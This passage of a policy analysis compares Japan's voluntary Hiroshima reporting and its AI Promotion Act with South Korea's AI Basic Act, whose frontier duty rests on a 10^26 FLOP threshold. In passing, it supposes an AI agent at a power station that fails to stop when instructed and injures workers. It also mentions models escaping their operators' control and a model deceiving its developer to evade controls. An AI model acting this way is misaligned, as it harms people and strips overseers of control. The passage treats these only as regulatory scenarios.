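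Version 2.0 addresses some of these criticisms with its tick-boxes and separate tracks for developers and users of AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, judges it an improvement but objects that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any of the risks it faces or how it reduces them. The study recommends requiring companies to link each safeguard to a particular risk. For example, a developer that reported a filter on biology questions would have to state which misuse the filter was meant to prevent.

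### Whether this is a frontier commitment

Japan can fairly claim to have kept this work going since the Seoul summit. It had launched the process before the Bletchley summit and built the Friends Group around it, and it hosted the group's first in-person meeting in February 2025, after Kishida had left office. In 2026 its communications ministry published a guide in Japanese to help more companies report. The Paris Call of November 2026 also mentions the process.

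A supporter of voluntary reporting, speaking at a November 2025 event summarised by the University of Tokyo (2026), said that the aim was for the reports to build trust, and that this trust would bring companies business. A customer choosing between two AI suppliers could read how each tests its models, which would give the supplier with better practices a reason to publish them. The speaker wanted the framework to become a global standard.

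Critics can reply that this incentive is weakest for the most dangerous risks. A bank that buys an AI system has good reason to care about leaks of its data, but much less reason to pay extra for protection against a pathogen that a stranger might make with the same model. A developer that wants to avoid awkward questions about such risks can stay out of the process or answer vaguely, and the OECD will not check its answers.

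Defenders of the Hiroshima framework can partly answer this criticism by pointing out that it supplies a common form, a public register of reports and a yearly update, all of which the equally voluntary Seoul commitments lacked. Once a company has published a claim, journalists, researchers and rival firms can test it. A government that later wants to legislate can also see which questions companies are able to answer. Bogen and colleagues expect policymakers to benefit eventually, but doubt that public reporting alone is enough to ensure good risk management.

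This answer is convincing for a report like OpenAI's, which contains commitments that outsiders can hold the company to. It is much less convincing for reports that never mention severe risk, and most of the Japanese participants are in businesses that give them little to say about it. The process has also required little of Japan. The government has not had to overrule a company or defy an ally, and a firm can finish the questionnaire in an afternoon.

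Japan deserves only part of the credit for the recent shift in focus towards severe risk. The OECD wrote version 2.0 and launched it under a French presidency of the G7, and French organisations published more reports in 2026 than Japanese ones. Japan has been consistently committed to openness about AI in general. That has included frontier risk since 2023, and more clearly since May 2026, but the Japanese government has let each company decide how much to disclose.

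## How Japan went from a planned frontier law to the AI Promotion Act, 2024 to 2025

In early 2024 Japan seemed likely to go beyond voluntary reporting and put legal duties on frontier developers. Members of a ruling-party working group had outlined such a law, and officials were considering one. But the AI Promotion Act that parliament passed on 28 May 2025 has no penalties and no special duties for frontier developers.

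### The proposals of early 2024

The most detailed proposal was *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, February 2024), which outlined a "Basic Act for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Four lawyers and a law professor wrote it as volunteers for an AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), as a private proposal and not party policy.

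The group worried that the government would know too little about models used in Japan. In one of its two scenarios, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government has no information about the model's training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong at a Western developer that normally shares information with Japan voluntarily, and the developer deals first with American and European regulators, who have legal powers over it. The Japanese government finds out less, and later, while the damage may be spreading.

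The proposed law would have worked in five steps.

1. The government designates certain developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses. It chooses them by the scale and purpose of their models. The group left the exact criteria open.
2. Each designated developer takes on seven duties.
3. Companies or industry bodies write the detailed standards, such as how often to test.
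4. The developer reports regularly to the government or to a body such as the AI safety institute. The government reviews the reports, publishes its findings and can demand corrections. If a developer neglects its duties or an incident occurs, officials can require more information and inspect its premises.
5. A developer that breaks its reporting duty or disobeys an order faces a financial surcharge or criminal penalties. The group did not propose any amounts.

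The seven duties were to:

- test models in areas of especially high risk, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights
- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what the AI can and cannot do
- promote research on the risks of AI to society

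The group adapted these duties from promises that American companies made to the US government in 2023. The promise on testing explicitly included biological and cyber risks, so the Japanese proposal covered the harms at the centre of the Seoul agenda.

The proposed law would still have set no limit on how dangerous a model could be. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) notes that, unlike European regulation, the proposal did not include an immediate ban on particular models or services because of their content. It would mainly have made developers test their models and report the risks to the government.

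On 1 May 2024, *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says* (Allan, 2024) relayed a newspaper report that the government was considering similar rules for large AI developers, both Japanese and foreign. Developers might have to report areas of risk or face fines, and the government would submit a bill to parliament in 2025.

Three weeks later, on 22 May, the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials, presented its own paper to the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of expert advisers (AI Strategy Council minutes, 2024). Ministers in Seoul adopted their statement on severe risks the same day. The team's *General Understanding on AI Legal System* (2024) noted that Japan had no hard law of the kind that Europe and the United States were introducing for large or high-risk AI. It discussed "co-regulation", in which parliament sets the basic duties and public and private experts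 work out the details. It also reported calls for the government to issue improvement orders and publish the names of companies whose AI was open to abuse.

Hiroki Habuka, in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, reads both papers as recommending new regulation of large foundation models. This is fair for the February proposal, but in the May paper the officials said only that Japan should examine whether it needed such rules. They also warned that a model's size might not match its performance, and that a regulator that did not understand the technology could come under the influence of the companies it supervised.

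### The study group and its interim report

Kishida, still prime minister, attended the first meeting of a new AI Policy Study Group on 2 August 2024. According to the minutes (AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group, 2024), he called it the effective start of a debate about AI rules, including whether Japan needed a law. He set out four principles: balancing risk and innovation, keeping the rules flexible, fitting them to international guidelines, and making sure the government bought and used AI properly.

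Two of the five people behind the February proposal for a frontier law were in the study group, and a third was on its parent body, the AI Strategy Council. The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo chaired both bodies.

The members, whom the minutes do not name, disagreed about legally binding rules. One wanted little new regulation for now but suggested that model developers report regularly on their risk management and promptly on serious incidents. Another warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, companies would have no reason to develop AI in Japan. A third had explained Japan's voluntary guidelines to foreign companies, which lost interest once they heard that there were no penalties. This member said that major companies followed the guidelines anyway, but that Japan also needed legal powers to obtain information.

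The group heard from 15 experts and organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It held its last hearing on 12 September and next met on 26 December to discuss a draft report. Between those meetings, Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida as prime minister, the LDP lost its parliamentary majority and Donald Trump won the US presidential election.

At a half-hour joint meeting that day, the members approved the draft without objection and Ishiba ordered ministers to prepare a bill. The AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's minutes of the December 2024 meeting record comments on consumer fraud, hiring software and the needs of business, but none on weapons or loss of control. Matsuo defended the design as more advanced than a simple choice between hard and soft law, because it would give the government some power to investigate while leaving most rules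 flexible.

The AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's *Interim Report* (2025), published in its final version on 4 February 2025, proposed that legal restrictions should apply only where the government could not expect voluntary efforts to work. It recommended a central body to coordinate AI policy, official guidelines based on the Hiroshima process, and a law under which the government could ask companies for information. After a serious incident, or when one seemed likely, officials would investigate, advise those involved and inform the public.

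The experts dealt with frontier risks in only a few lines. They recognised that AI could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but left it to the relevant ministries to consider further measures. They also listed AI risks beside the Japanese laws that applied to each. For the risk that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person), they wrote "none" under existing laws and proposed nothing specific to fill that gap.

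### Why the plan changed

Habuka attributes the change mainly to events abroad. In early 2024 the United States and the European Union both seemed to be tightening their rules for large models, and Japan had reason to do the same. By the end of the year many Europeans feared that regulation was holding back their economies, and Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

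The timing supports only part of this explanation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, almost four weeks after the study group had approved its draft. The AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report (Tentative)*, an English translation of that draft, describes the order as still in force and already contains the rule that law should apply only where voluntary effort fails. The revocation therefore can't have caused the change, although the group's members may have seen it coming after the November election. Japan also chose not to align itself with the EU, which kept its extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

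Domestic politics probably mattered too. Habuka argues that a government without a majority would have struggled to pass an ambitious law. But in a survey the study group cited, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, so a stricter bill might have found support outside the LDP.

The experts based their own case for restraint partly on existing law. Japan already regulates medical devices and vehicles, whether or not they contain AI, and its criminal law covers fraud and the creation of computer viruses. Ministries that know these fields can judge the dangers better than a general AI regulator could. This works well for a faulty diagnostic tool but less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen, because criminal law applies mainly after a person has misused the model, and no ministry oversees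 its developer.

The other main argument was that Japan was falling behind. In Japan, 9.1% of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among businesses, the figures were 46.8% in Japan and 84.7% in the United States. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Bill* adds that private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. The experts feared that new rules would make Japanese companies, which tend to be careful about compliance, hold back more than the law required.

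These figures are a good reason not to burden the many businesses that use AI, but they have little bearing on a law for a handful of frontier developers, most of them foreign. The February proposal would have placed no new duties on a bank or shop that used a chatbot. Distrust may even be one cause of low use. In a survey of 620 people who were unsure about generative AI or did not want to use it, 22% said they would want to use it if there were a proper way to monitor and audit it.

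The study group also doubted that training compute was a good measure of risk, because developers had begun to build capable models that did not depend on scale. This is a sound objection to relying on compute alone, but Japan could have designated frontier developers without a fixed compute threshold. The February proposal had left its criteria open, and the May paper had suggested considering a model's size and use together.

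The government seriously considered legal duties for frontier developers, then decided against them within a year of the Seoul summit. This is the clearest sign so far of a Japanese retreat from the frontier-risk agenda. But the government had never adopted the earlier plan, an option that some party advisers had strongly supported and its own officials had raised as a question.

### What the Act contains

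The Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 (Fukuoka, *Reading the New AI Law*, 2025). Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the parts on the government's AI plan and headquarters followed on 1 September. The Act has 28 articles, and One Asia Lawyers' *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026) finds that in substance only Article 7 is addressed to companies.

**Article 7** encourages businesses that develop, offer or use AI to use it actively. It also calls for them to cooperate with government policy, though sources differ on how strong this requirement is. The Prime Minister's Office's *Outline of the AI Act* states that businesses "must" cooperate, while *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this as a duty only to make reasonable efforts. In practice the difference is small, because a company that refuses faces no fine or other penalty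 under either reading.

Article 16 contains the government's main powers. Officials can gather information about AI and analyse cases in which it has harmed people's rights or interests. They can then give businesses guidance, advice and information. Ishiba had told parliament that the planned law would let the government start with guidance and take stronger measures if that failed. The official outline of the Act mentions guidance and advice, but no power to give companies orders.

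Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to draw up guidelines that match international norms. The Act also creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all other cabinet ministers, and requires a national Basic Plan for AI.

Supplementary Article 2 of the Act requires the government to review the law and take further measures if necessary. This gives later governments an established way to introduce stronger rules.

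Under the Act, the government may also be able to name companies publicly, but the official outline does not list this as a formal sanction. FPF cites Japanese press reports that officials were expected to have this power in serious cases. The study group had recommended telling the public what an investigation found.

### What Tokyo could do about a dangerous model

Suppose an American company releases a model in Japan, and researchers then find that it gives novices useful help in making a pathogen. Nobody has yet used it to cause harm.

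Before the release, the Act would not have required the company to test the model, notify the government or give Japan's safety institute access. Officials might learn of the danger from the researchers, a foreign government or the press.

The government could then open an inquiry under Article 16 and ask the company for its test results. The power to analyse harmful cases might not apply, because nobody has been hurt, but officials could use their general power to gather information. The study group wanted foreign companies to follow the same rules as Japanese ones and suggested approaching them through their branches or representatives in Japan. The company should cooperate under Article 7. If it refused, officials could ask again or make the refusal public, but they could not fine it or search its offices.

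If the inquiry confirmed the danger, the government could advise the company to block the harmful answers or withdraw the model until it had done so. It could also warn Japanese businesses that had built services on the model. A company with many corporate customers in Japan would probably listen, because it would lose business after a public warning, but a developer with no Japanese office might ignore the advice. A developer that had already published the model's weights could not recall the copies people had downloaded, even if it wanted to.

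The Japanese government has more control over its own use of AI. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a powerful, inexpensive model in January 2025, the government warned its ministries that DeepSeek stored data on servers in China. It placed no specific restrictions on private companies, and many technology firms adapted the model for their own products, as Habuka reports. In the pathogen case, officials could likewise keep the model out of government offices without stopping anyone else from using it.

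The February 2024 proposal would have given the government a stronger position.

| | Proposal of February 2024 | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of large foundation models | All businesses that develop, offer or use AI |
| Safety testing | Duty to test in high-risk areas | No duty |
| Reports to government | Regular reports | Cooperation on request |
| Inspection of premises | Yes, after a breach or incident | No |
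| Correcting a problem | Government can demand it | Guidance and advice |
| Penalties | Surcharges or criminal penalties | None |

Under the earlier plan, the company would already have had to test for such dangers and report regularly on its precautions. It might still have missed this one or described it vaguely, but officials could have inspected its records, demanded a correction and punished it for disobeying an order. The Act leaves Japan exposed to the problem Tonomura and colleagues described, in which a developer answers first to the governments that can compel it.

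### The plan and guidelines of December 2025

The government filled in some of the detail in December 2025. Its first Basic Plan under the Act set out policy on AI research and use, and directs the government's own work. The Guidelines for Appropriateness, which the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted on 19 December under Article 13, cover how researchers and businesses should behave.

The guidelines are soft law, but One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to assume they can ignore them. Together with the older AI Guidelines for Business, the guidelines describe the conduct that the authorities expect. Officials giving advice under Article 16 can cite a published standard instead of a personal opinion, and business customers can write the same standard into contracts.

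It is less clear how much this helps with frontier risk. The study group had suggested that the guidelines cover ways to reduce inappropriate outputs, information about a system's risks, and openness about training data. A frontier developer could do all of this without setting a level of danger at which it would withhold a model. The government revised the Basic Plan in mid-2026 and promised to continually review its AI rules, including the Act.

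### The case for a light law, and its critics

Habuka supports the light approach. He argues that AI mostly makes existing dangers worse and seldom creates new ones, so Japan can reasonably rely on the laws it already has. Researchers also can't yet measure the safety of advanced models well, which makes it hard to write precise legal duties. A rule based on 2025 tests might soon require companies to run checks that no longer reveal much.

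Supporters also argue that cooperation can produce better information than compulsion, because companies that expect officials to use their reports against them will disclose as little as possible. Habuka wanted the government to collect examples of good practice, protect sensitive information and avoid criticising only the companies that had helped. FPF adds that public criticism can be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where companies value their reputation highly.

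Investors may add to this pressure. Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026), in *A Proposal for Ensuring Appropriate AI, Starting from Transparency*, point out that shareholders have filed more proposals about AI transparency since 2023. They recommend encouraging companies to publish voluntary reports, because countries now differ too much for their laws to converge soon. Kudo had sat on the study group, and Ema on the AI Strategy Council.

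As with the Hiroshima reports, these incentives are weakest for rare, severe harms, which customers and investors may never hear about. The claim that AI mostly worsens existing dangers also does not cover loss of control, and the study group itself could not name a Japanese law that does.

Another defence is that Japan would have found strict rules hard to enforce. Officials wrote in their May 2024 paper that it might be difficult to make foreign developers obey Japanese law online. But most large developers want to do business in Japan, and a fine or an order would give them a stronger reason to answer officials' questions than a request does. The member had already seen the weakness of relying on goodwill when foreign contacts lost interest on hearing that there were no penalties.

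Some criticism concerned how the government made the law. Habuka liked the result but objected to the study group's closed discussions and called for an open process with a wider range of experts. The timetable also left little time to reconsider. The public could comment on the draft report until 23 January 2025. That same month, before the group had issued its final report, the Cabinet Office prepared *Explanatory Material for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau* (2025), an article-by-article explanation of the bill for the government's legal office.

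The Act was a modest step forward, so describing it simply as deregulation can be misleading. Before 2025 Japan had no law specifically about AI. The Act gave the government a clear basis for investigating AI and a duty to revisit its rules. CSIS (2025), in a later white paper on Japanese policy, describes the bill as strengthening the country's legal efforts. The Act still fell well short of what Tonomura and colleagues had proposed.

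By June 2026, a panel of the ruling LDP had found that the rules under the Act lacked strong enforcement and had asked the government to consider penalties for companies that ignored its guidelines, according to CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*. The panel was concerned about deepfakes and the unauthorised use of copyrighted work, not weapons or loss of control.

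## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its compute threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, the same day that Japan's expert panels approved their plan for a law without special duties for frontier developers. The South Korean Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of AI systems that meet three criteria, including a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, to manage the risks of those systems and report to the science ministry. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met all three criteria.

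### How the Act came about

An earlier draft law failed to pass before the Seoul summit. Lawmakers then merged competing bills into a single text, which passed with bipartisan support twelve days after the Assembly impeached President Yoon, the summit's host. The Act therefore did not depend on his political survival. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the science ministry, later conceded that the law was not perfect. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," he told reporters (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

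The clearest link between the summit and the Act is the AI Safety Institute. Yoon announced plans for it at the summit, it opened in November 2024, and Article 12 of the Act gave it a legal basis. Article 32 is harder to trace to the summit. Like the companies' Seoul promises, it calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, but the EU had adopted similar duties earlier in 2024, and lawmakers could have taken the idea from either. The government did not emphasize the frontier duty at the time. When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the vote, it highlighted new public bodies, support for the AI industry, and trust in high-impact and generative AI.

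Most of the Act is about promoting AI. In the English list of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 14 of the original 43 articles deal with developing the technology and the industry, and six deal with the duties of AI businesses. Lawmakers later added three more articles, all in the part on industry. Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, that lawmakers describe 80–90% of the Act as promotion.

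The Act left the compute threshold to an enforcement decree. The ministry had planned to publish a draft of the decree by the end of June 2025 but did not do so until 8 September. The draft set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's revoked executive order. Because the decree can be changed without a new vote in parliament, a later government could lower the threshold to cover more developers or raise it until it covered none.

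### Three sets of duties

The Act regulates generative AI, high-impact AI and high-performance AI, each in a different way.

A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with it and must label its output. For most output, the label can be machine-readable, such as a hidden watermark, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise.

Whether a system counts as **high-impact AI** depends on how it is used. To qualify, it must be used in one of the ten fields listed in the Act, which include energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending. It must also have a serious effect on people, as a lawyer explains in Jeong (2026), *The Unfamiliar Name "High-Impact AI"*. For example, software that corrects spelling in job applications would not qualify, but software that ranks the applicants probably would. Companies must check whether a system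 qualifies before they launch it. If it does, they must plan for its risks, explain its results, protect users and have people supervise it.

Whether a system counts as **high-performance AI** depends mainly on how its developer built it, and Article 32 applies regardless of the field it is used in. The same system can fall into more than one category. For example, a bank that screened loans with a very large model could be subject to all three sets of rules.

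Most companies are concerned with the Act's rules on transparency and high-impact AI. By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, according to Cho (2026), in *"Interpretation Gaps" Throughout the AI Basic Act*. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI, which left 132 for all other subjects, including Article 32. This is unsurprising, since thousands of firms use chatbots and very few could train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Complaints about the Act as a whole are therefore usually weak evidence of problems with its rules for frontier AI.

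### What Article 32 requires

The developer of a high-performance system has three duties.

1. It must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, from development and training to everyday use.
2. It must set up a risk management system to monitor safety incidents and respond to them.
3. It must submit the results of this work to the science minister.

According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the Act creates the duties and the decree defines which systems they cover. Below the decree, a ministerial notice would set binding rules on method and timing, and guidelines offer advice and sample forms.

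The guidelines, published the day the Act took effect, explain how to decide whether a system is covered, look for foreseeable risks, escalate an incident inside the company and submit results. But Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* classes them as a reference to help companies comply, and Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls them interpretive and not legally binding. The notice was still a draft in August 2026, so for at least the first seven months developers had a legal duty to report but no binding rules on when and how.

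The ministry's first draft of the notice, from September 2025, would have given a developer three months to submit its results after confirming that a system was covered. The developer would then have had to report every year, within a month of any major change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

By August 2026 the ministry had drafted stricter incident rules. The new draft would require three reports, according to BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. The developer would notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident and describe its initial response within seven days of that first report. A report on the outcome, due within 15 days, would cover the cause, the scale of the harm, any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents and requires a report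 within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BSA objected to the short deadlines and asked the ministry to postpone the whole notice.

If a covered AI agent helping to run a power station failed to stop when instructed and injured two workers, the developer would have a day to report the accident, even if it did not yet know why the agent had failed to stop. Officials could then warn other power stations while the developer was still investigating.

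It is less clear that misuse would count. The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk becomes real, or serious harm to public safety arises, because of "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". An agent that ignores its operators has malfunctioned, but if a model gives a terrorist accurate advice on making a pathogen, its developer could argue that it did not malfunction. California's more specific definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

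The Korean draft defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights. That is broad enough to include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the 2025 drafts mentioned misuse and autonomy. It also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a developer could write at length about those two and very little about the dangers that ministers described in Seoul.

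Another weakness is that the Act might not cover AI that a company uses only internally. It defines an AI developer as a person who develops and provides AI, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The lawyer Kang Ji-won has warned that a bank using its own AI to screen loans might claim that it provides only loans, and so falls outside the Act (Kim, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Go?*, 2026). Under the same reading, if a frontier developer kept a powerful model for its own staff, Article 32 might not apply until the company offered the model to someone else. Such a model could still escape its operators' control or help an employee plan an attack.

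### The three criteria for high-performance AI

A system counts as high-performance AI only if all of the following are true.

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP in total to train it.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a widespread and significant effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Training compute is therefore not enough on its own. Shin & Kim, BSA and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* all list the three criteria together in their accounts of the decree now in force. Some summaries suggest that compute is enough, such as the law firm Cooley's, which describes systems above 10^26 FLOP as high-performance AI without mentioning the other criteria. Baker Botts described the September 2025 drafts as also covering systems "otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, which would have given the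 ministry a second way to bring a model under the rule.

The extra criteria make the rule more precise, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to predict the weather, for example, might have no dangerous abilities to report. But they also make the rule easier to avoid. A company can calculate its training compute, but whether a technology is among "the most advanced" is a matter of opinion, and the answer changes as rivals release better models. The developer of a two-year-old chatbot could argue that its model no longer qualified, even if the model was as useful to a criminal as when it was released.

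Article 32 does not cover models below the compute threshold, however dangerous they are. A small model trained on specialised biology data, for example, could worry experts more than a general chatbot fifty times its size.

Lee makes a different mistake, defining the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*. The decree refers to the total number of operations in training. The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" can be the plural of FLOP, while "FLOPS" usually means operations per second, a measure of computing speed. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would require a hundred billion chips that each performed 10^15 per second, so under Lee's definition the rule could not apply to anyone.

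### How to calculate training compute

For the language models now in use, there is a simple estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which the model trains. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and these are the active parameters. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

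A model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters, trained on 1.67 × 10^13 (16.7 trillion) tokens, would just reach the Korean threshold. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by 6 gives 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training a model with 33 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the threshold. To reach the threshold without making the model larger, its developer would need about 500 trillion tokens.

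The total can also be estimated from the number of chips a developer has, and by that measure South Korean developers are probably far below the threshold. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the government was supplying 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips to each company in its national model project, and that about 10,000 might be enough to match the best American models (Seo 2026, *President Lee: "Prepare as if Mythos Access Will Be Blocked"*). If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second without a break, 753 chips would take a little over four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 10,000 would take less than four months.

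These figures are rough, since a chip's speed depends on how a company uses it and the companies may have other chips. But they suggest that the South Korean government could create the first domestic developer subject to Article 32. The government would then have a stake, through its industrial policy, in a company it was supposed to regulate.

Either estimate can leave out some of the computing that counts toward the threshold. The draft notice of August 2026 includes all computing related to training, such as data preparation and fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). It lets a developer exclude computing that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities. An abandoned training run might qualify, but the draft does not define "substantial contribution", and a developer slightly above the threshold would have a reason to interpret the exception broadly.

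Fine-tuning can also place the duties on a company that didn't train the original model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, and a second company uses another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the fine-tuning counts as a "substantial modification" and the system meets the other two criteria, the second company takes on all the duties, including those for the original training. BSA reasonably objects that this company may know nothing about the original data or test results, while the developer that does know would have no duties under Article 32.

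### Which models the rule covers

In January 2026 the government said it believed no existing model, in South Korea or abroad, met the criteria, so the frontier duty applied to no one when it took effect.

A compute threshold can be sensible even if no model has reached it, because developers then know in advance what will happen when one does. Developers disclose little about how they train their best models, so the ministry may not have known how close the leading American companies were to the threshold. The criteria that depend on judgement also gave the ministry discretion to decide that a model was not covered.

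But the government's statement predates the more dangerous models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. According to *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels* (Ahn, 2026), they argued that the Act had only general rules for high-impact AI and lacked a proper safety system for high-risk models. They would have had less reason to propose the bill if Article 32 had been working as a rule for frontier models.

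The ministry was also reconsidering the threshold. In March 2026 it set up a working group of academics, companies and civil society organisations to improve the Act. According to BSA, which takes part, the group is expected to consider whether total training compute is still a suitable test, and whether the duty should apply to a model or to the finished system built on it. One model can be part of hundreds of products, so if the duty applied to systems, each product might need its own safety report, even though the most serious dangers would come from the model they shared.

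### Europe, California and the "world first" claim

The EU and California also use training compute to decide which models need special attention.

| | South Korea | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Is compute enough alone? | No, there are two other criteria | Usually, though a developer can contest the result | Yes, but the largest companies have extra duties |
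| Rules applied from | 22 January 2026 | August 2025 | January 2026 |

The European threshold is one-tenth of South Korea's. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In Europe, its developer would have to test it, reduce any severe risks and report serious incidents, but in South Korea the developer would have no duties under Article 32. The smaller model in the earlier example, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, is below all three thresholds.

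California uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as South Korea but does not also require a model to have the most advanced technology or a widespread effect on people's rights, so a developer that passes the threshold is covered even if a rival's model is better. The South Korean rule therefore covers the narrowest range of models of the three, although its proposed deadline for reporting incidents is the strictest.

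The EU's rules for general-purpose AI had applied for more than five months when the Korean Act took effect, and California's law was already in force. South Korean officials described the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, which is wrong if it means that no such duties existed before. The EU has both technical thresholds and rules based on how people use AI, although Jie contrasts South Korea's technical threshold with a European approach based on use.

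South Korea can claim to be the first country to bring in a national law of this kind only because the EU is not a country and California is a state. Ko, Mok and Kim, lawyers writing before the Act took effect, described it more accurately as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. South Korea had still gone further than Japan.

### How the Act reaches foreign developers

The AI Basic Act also covers systems built and run abroad if they affect users or the market in South Korea, with an exception for national security. Foreign companies build most frontier models, so a rule that covered only domestic developers would have little effect.

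A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if any of these applies:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million)
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million)
- it had an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
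- the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order

The representative, who must have an address or office in South Korea, submits the developer's safety results under Article 32. The representative also handles requests to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI and supports the safety measures for such systems. This gives officials a local contact whom they can hold to deadlines. Once the grace period ends, a foreign company that fails to appoint a required representative faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

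If an American model turned out to give novices useful help in making a pathogen, as in the earlier example, Japanese officials could ask its developer for information and advise it to act. In South Korea, if the model met all three criteria, the developer should already have looked for this danger, reduced it and reported the results. The ministry could order the company to correct a failure and fine it for refusing. A large developer could easily afford the fine, but it would still find the order harder to ignore than Japan's advice.

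If the same developer had used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or persuaded the ministry that its technology was no longer the most advanced, officials would have no Article 32 duty to enforce. The developer would still have to tell South Koreans that they were using generative AI, but that disclosure would not reduce the risk from the pathogen.

The rules on representatives also leave a gap for newcomers, because all the tests of size use figures from the previous year. If a foreign start-up launched in January and attracted five million South Korean users by March, those users would not oblige it to appoint a representative that year. A developer that published its weights for others to download might never need one, because it could have little revenue and no users of its own. Article 32 could still apply to both companies, but the ministry would have to enforce it against a developer without a representative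 in the country.

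## How South Korea softened enforcement, 2025 to 2026

If a developer breaks Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, the science ministry must first order it to correct the breach and can fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

In November 2025, two months before the Act took effect, the ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year (the "grace period"). It also interpreted the rules on high-impact AI so narrowly that very few systems fell under them. Over the same months it kept the compute threshold for frontier models and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents.

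### From a breach to a fine

Suppose a model meets all three criteria for high-performance AI, and its developer never checks whether it could help someone make a pathogen. If there were no grace period, the ministry would respond in four steps.

1. Officials learn of the possible breach, perhaps from researchers or the press.
2. They investigate under Article 40, which lets them request data and carry out inspections. According to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), this power covers suspected breaches of the frontier duty as well as of the rules on transparency and high-impact AI.
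3. If they find a breach, they order the developer to correct it. They can also suspend a service that threatens safety, Cooley notes.
4. If the developer disobeys the order, they can fine it.

The ministry can fine some other breaches immediately. According to Shin & Kim, these include failing to tell users in advance about AI, whereas failing to label AI output first leads to an order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide, describes the same two stages, an order and then a fine, for high-impact AI.

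| Duty | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|
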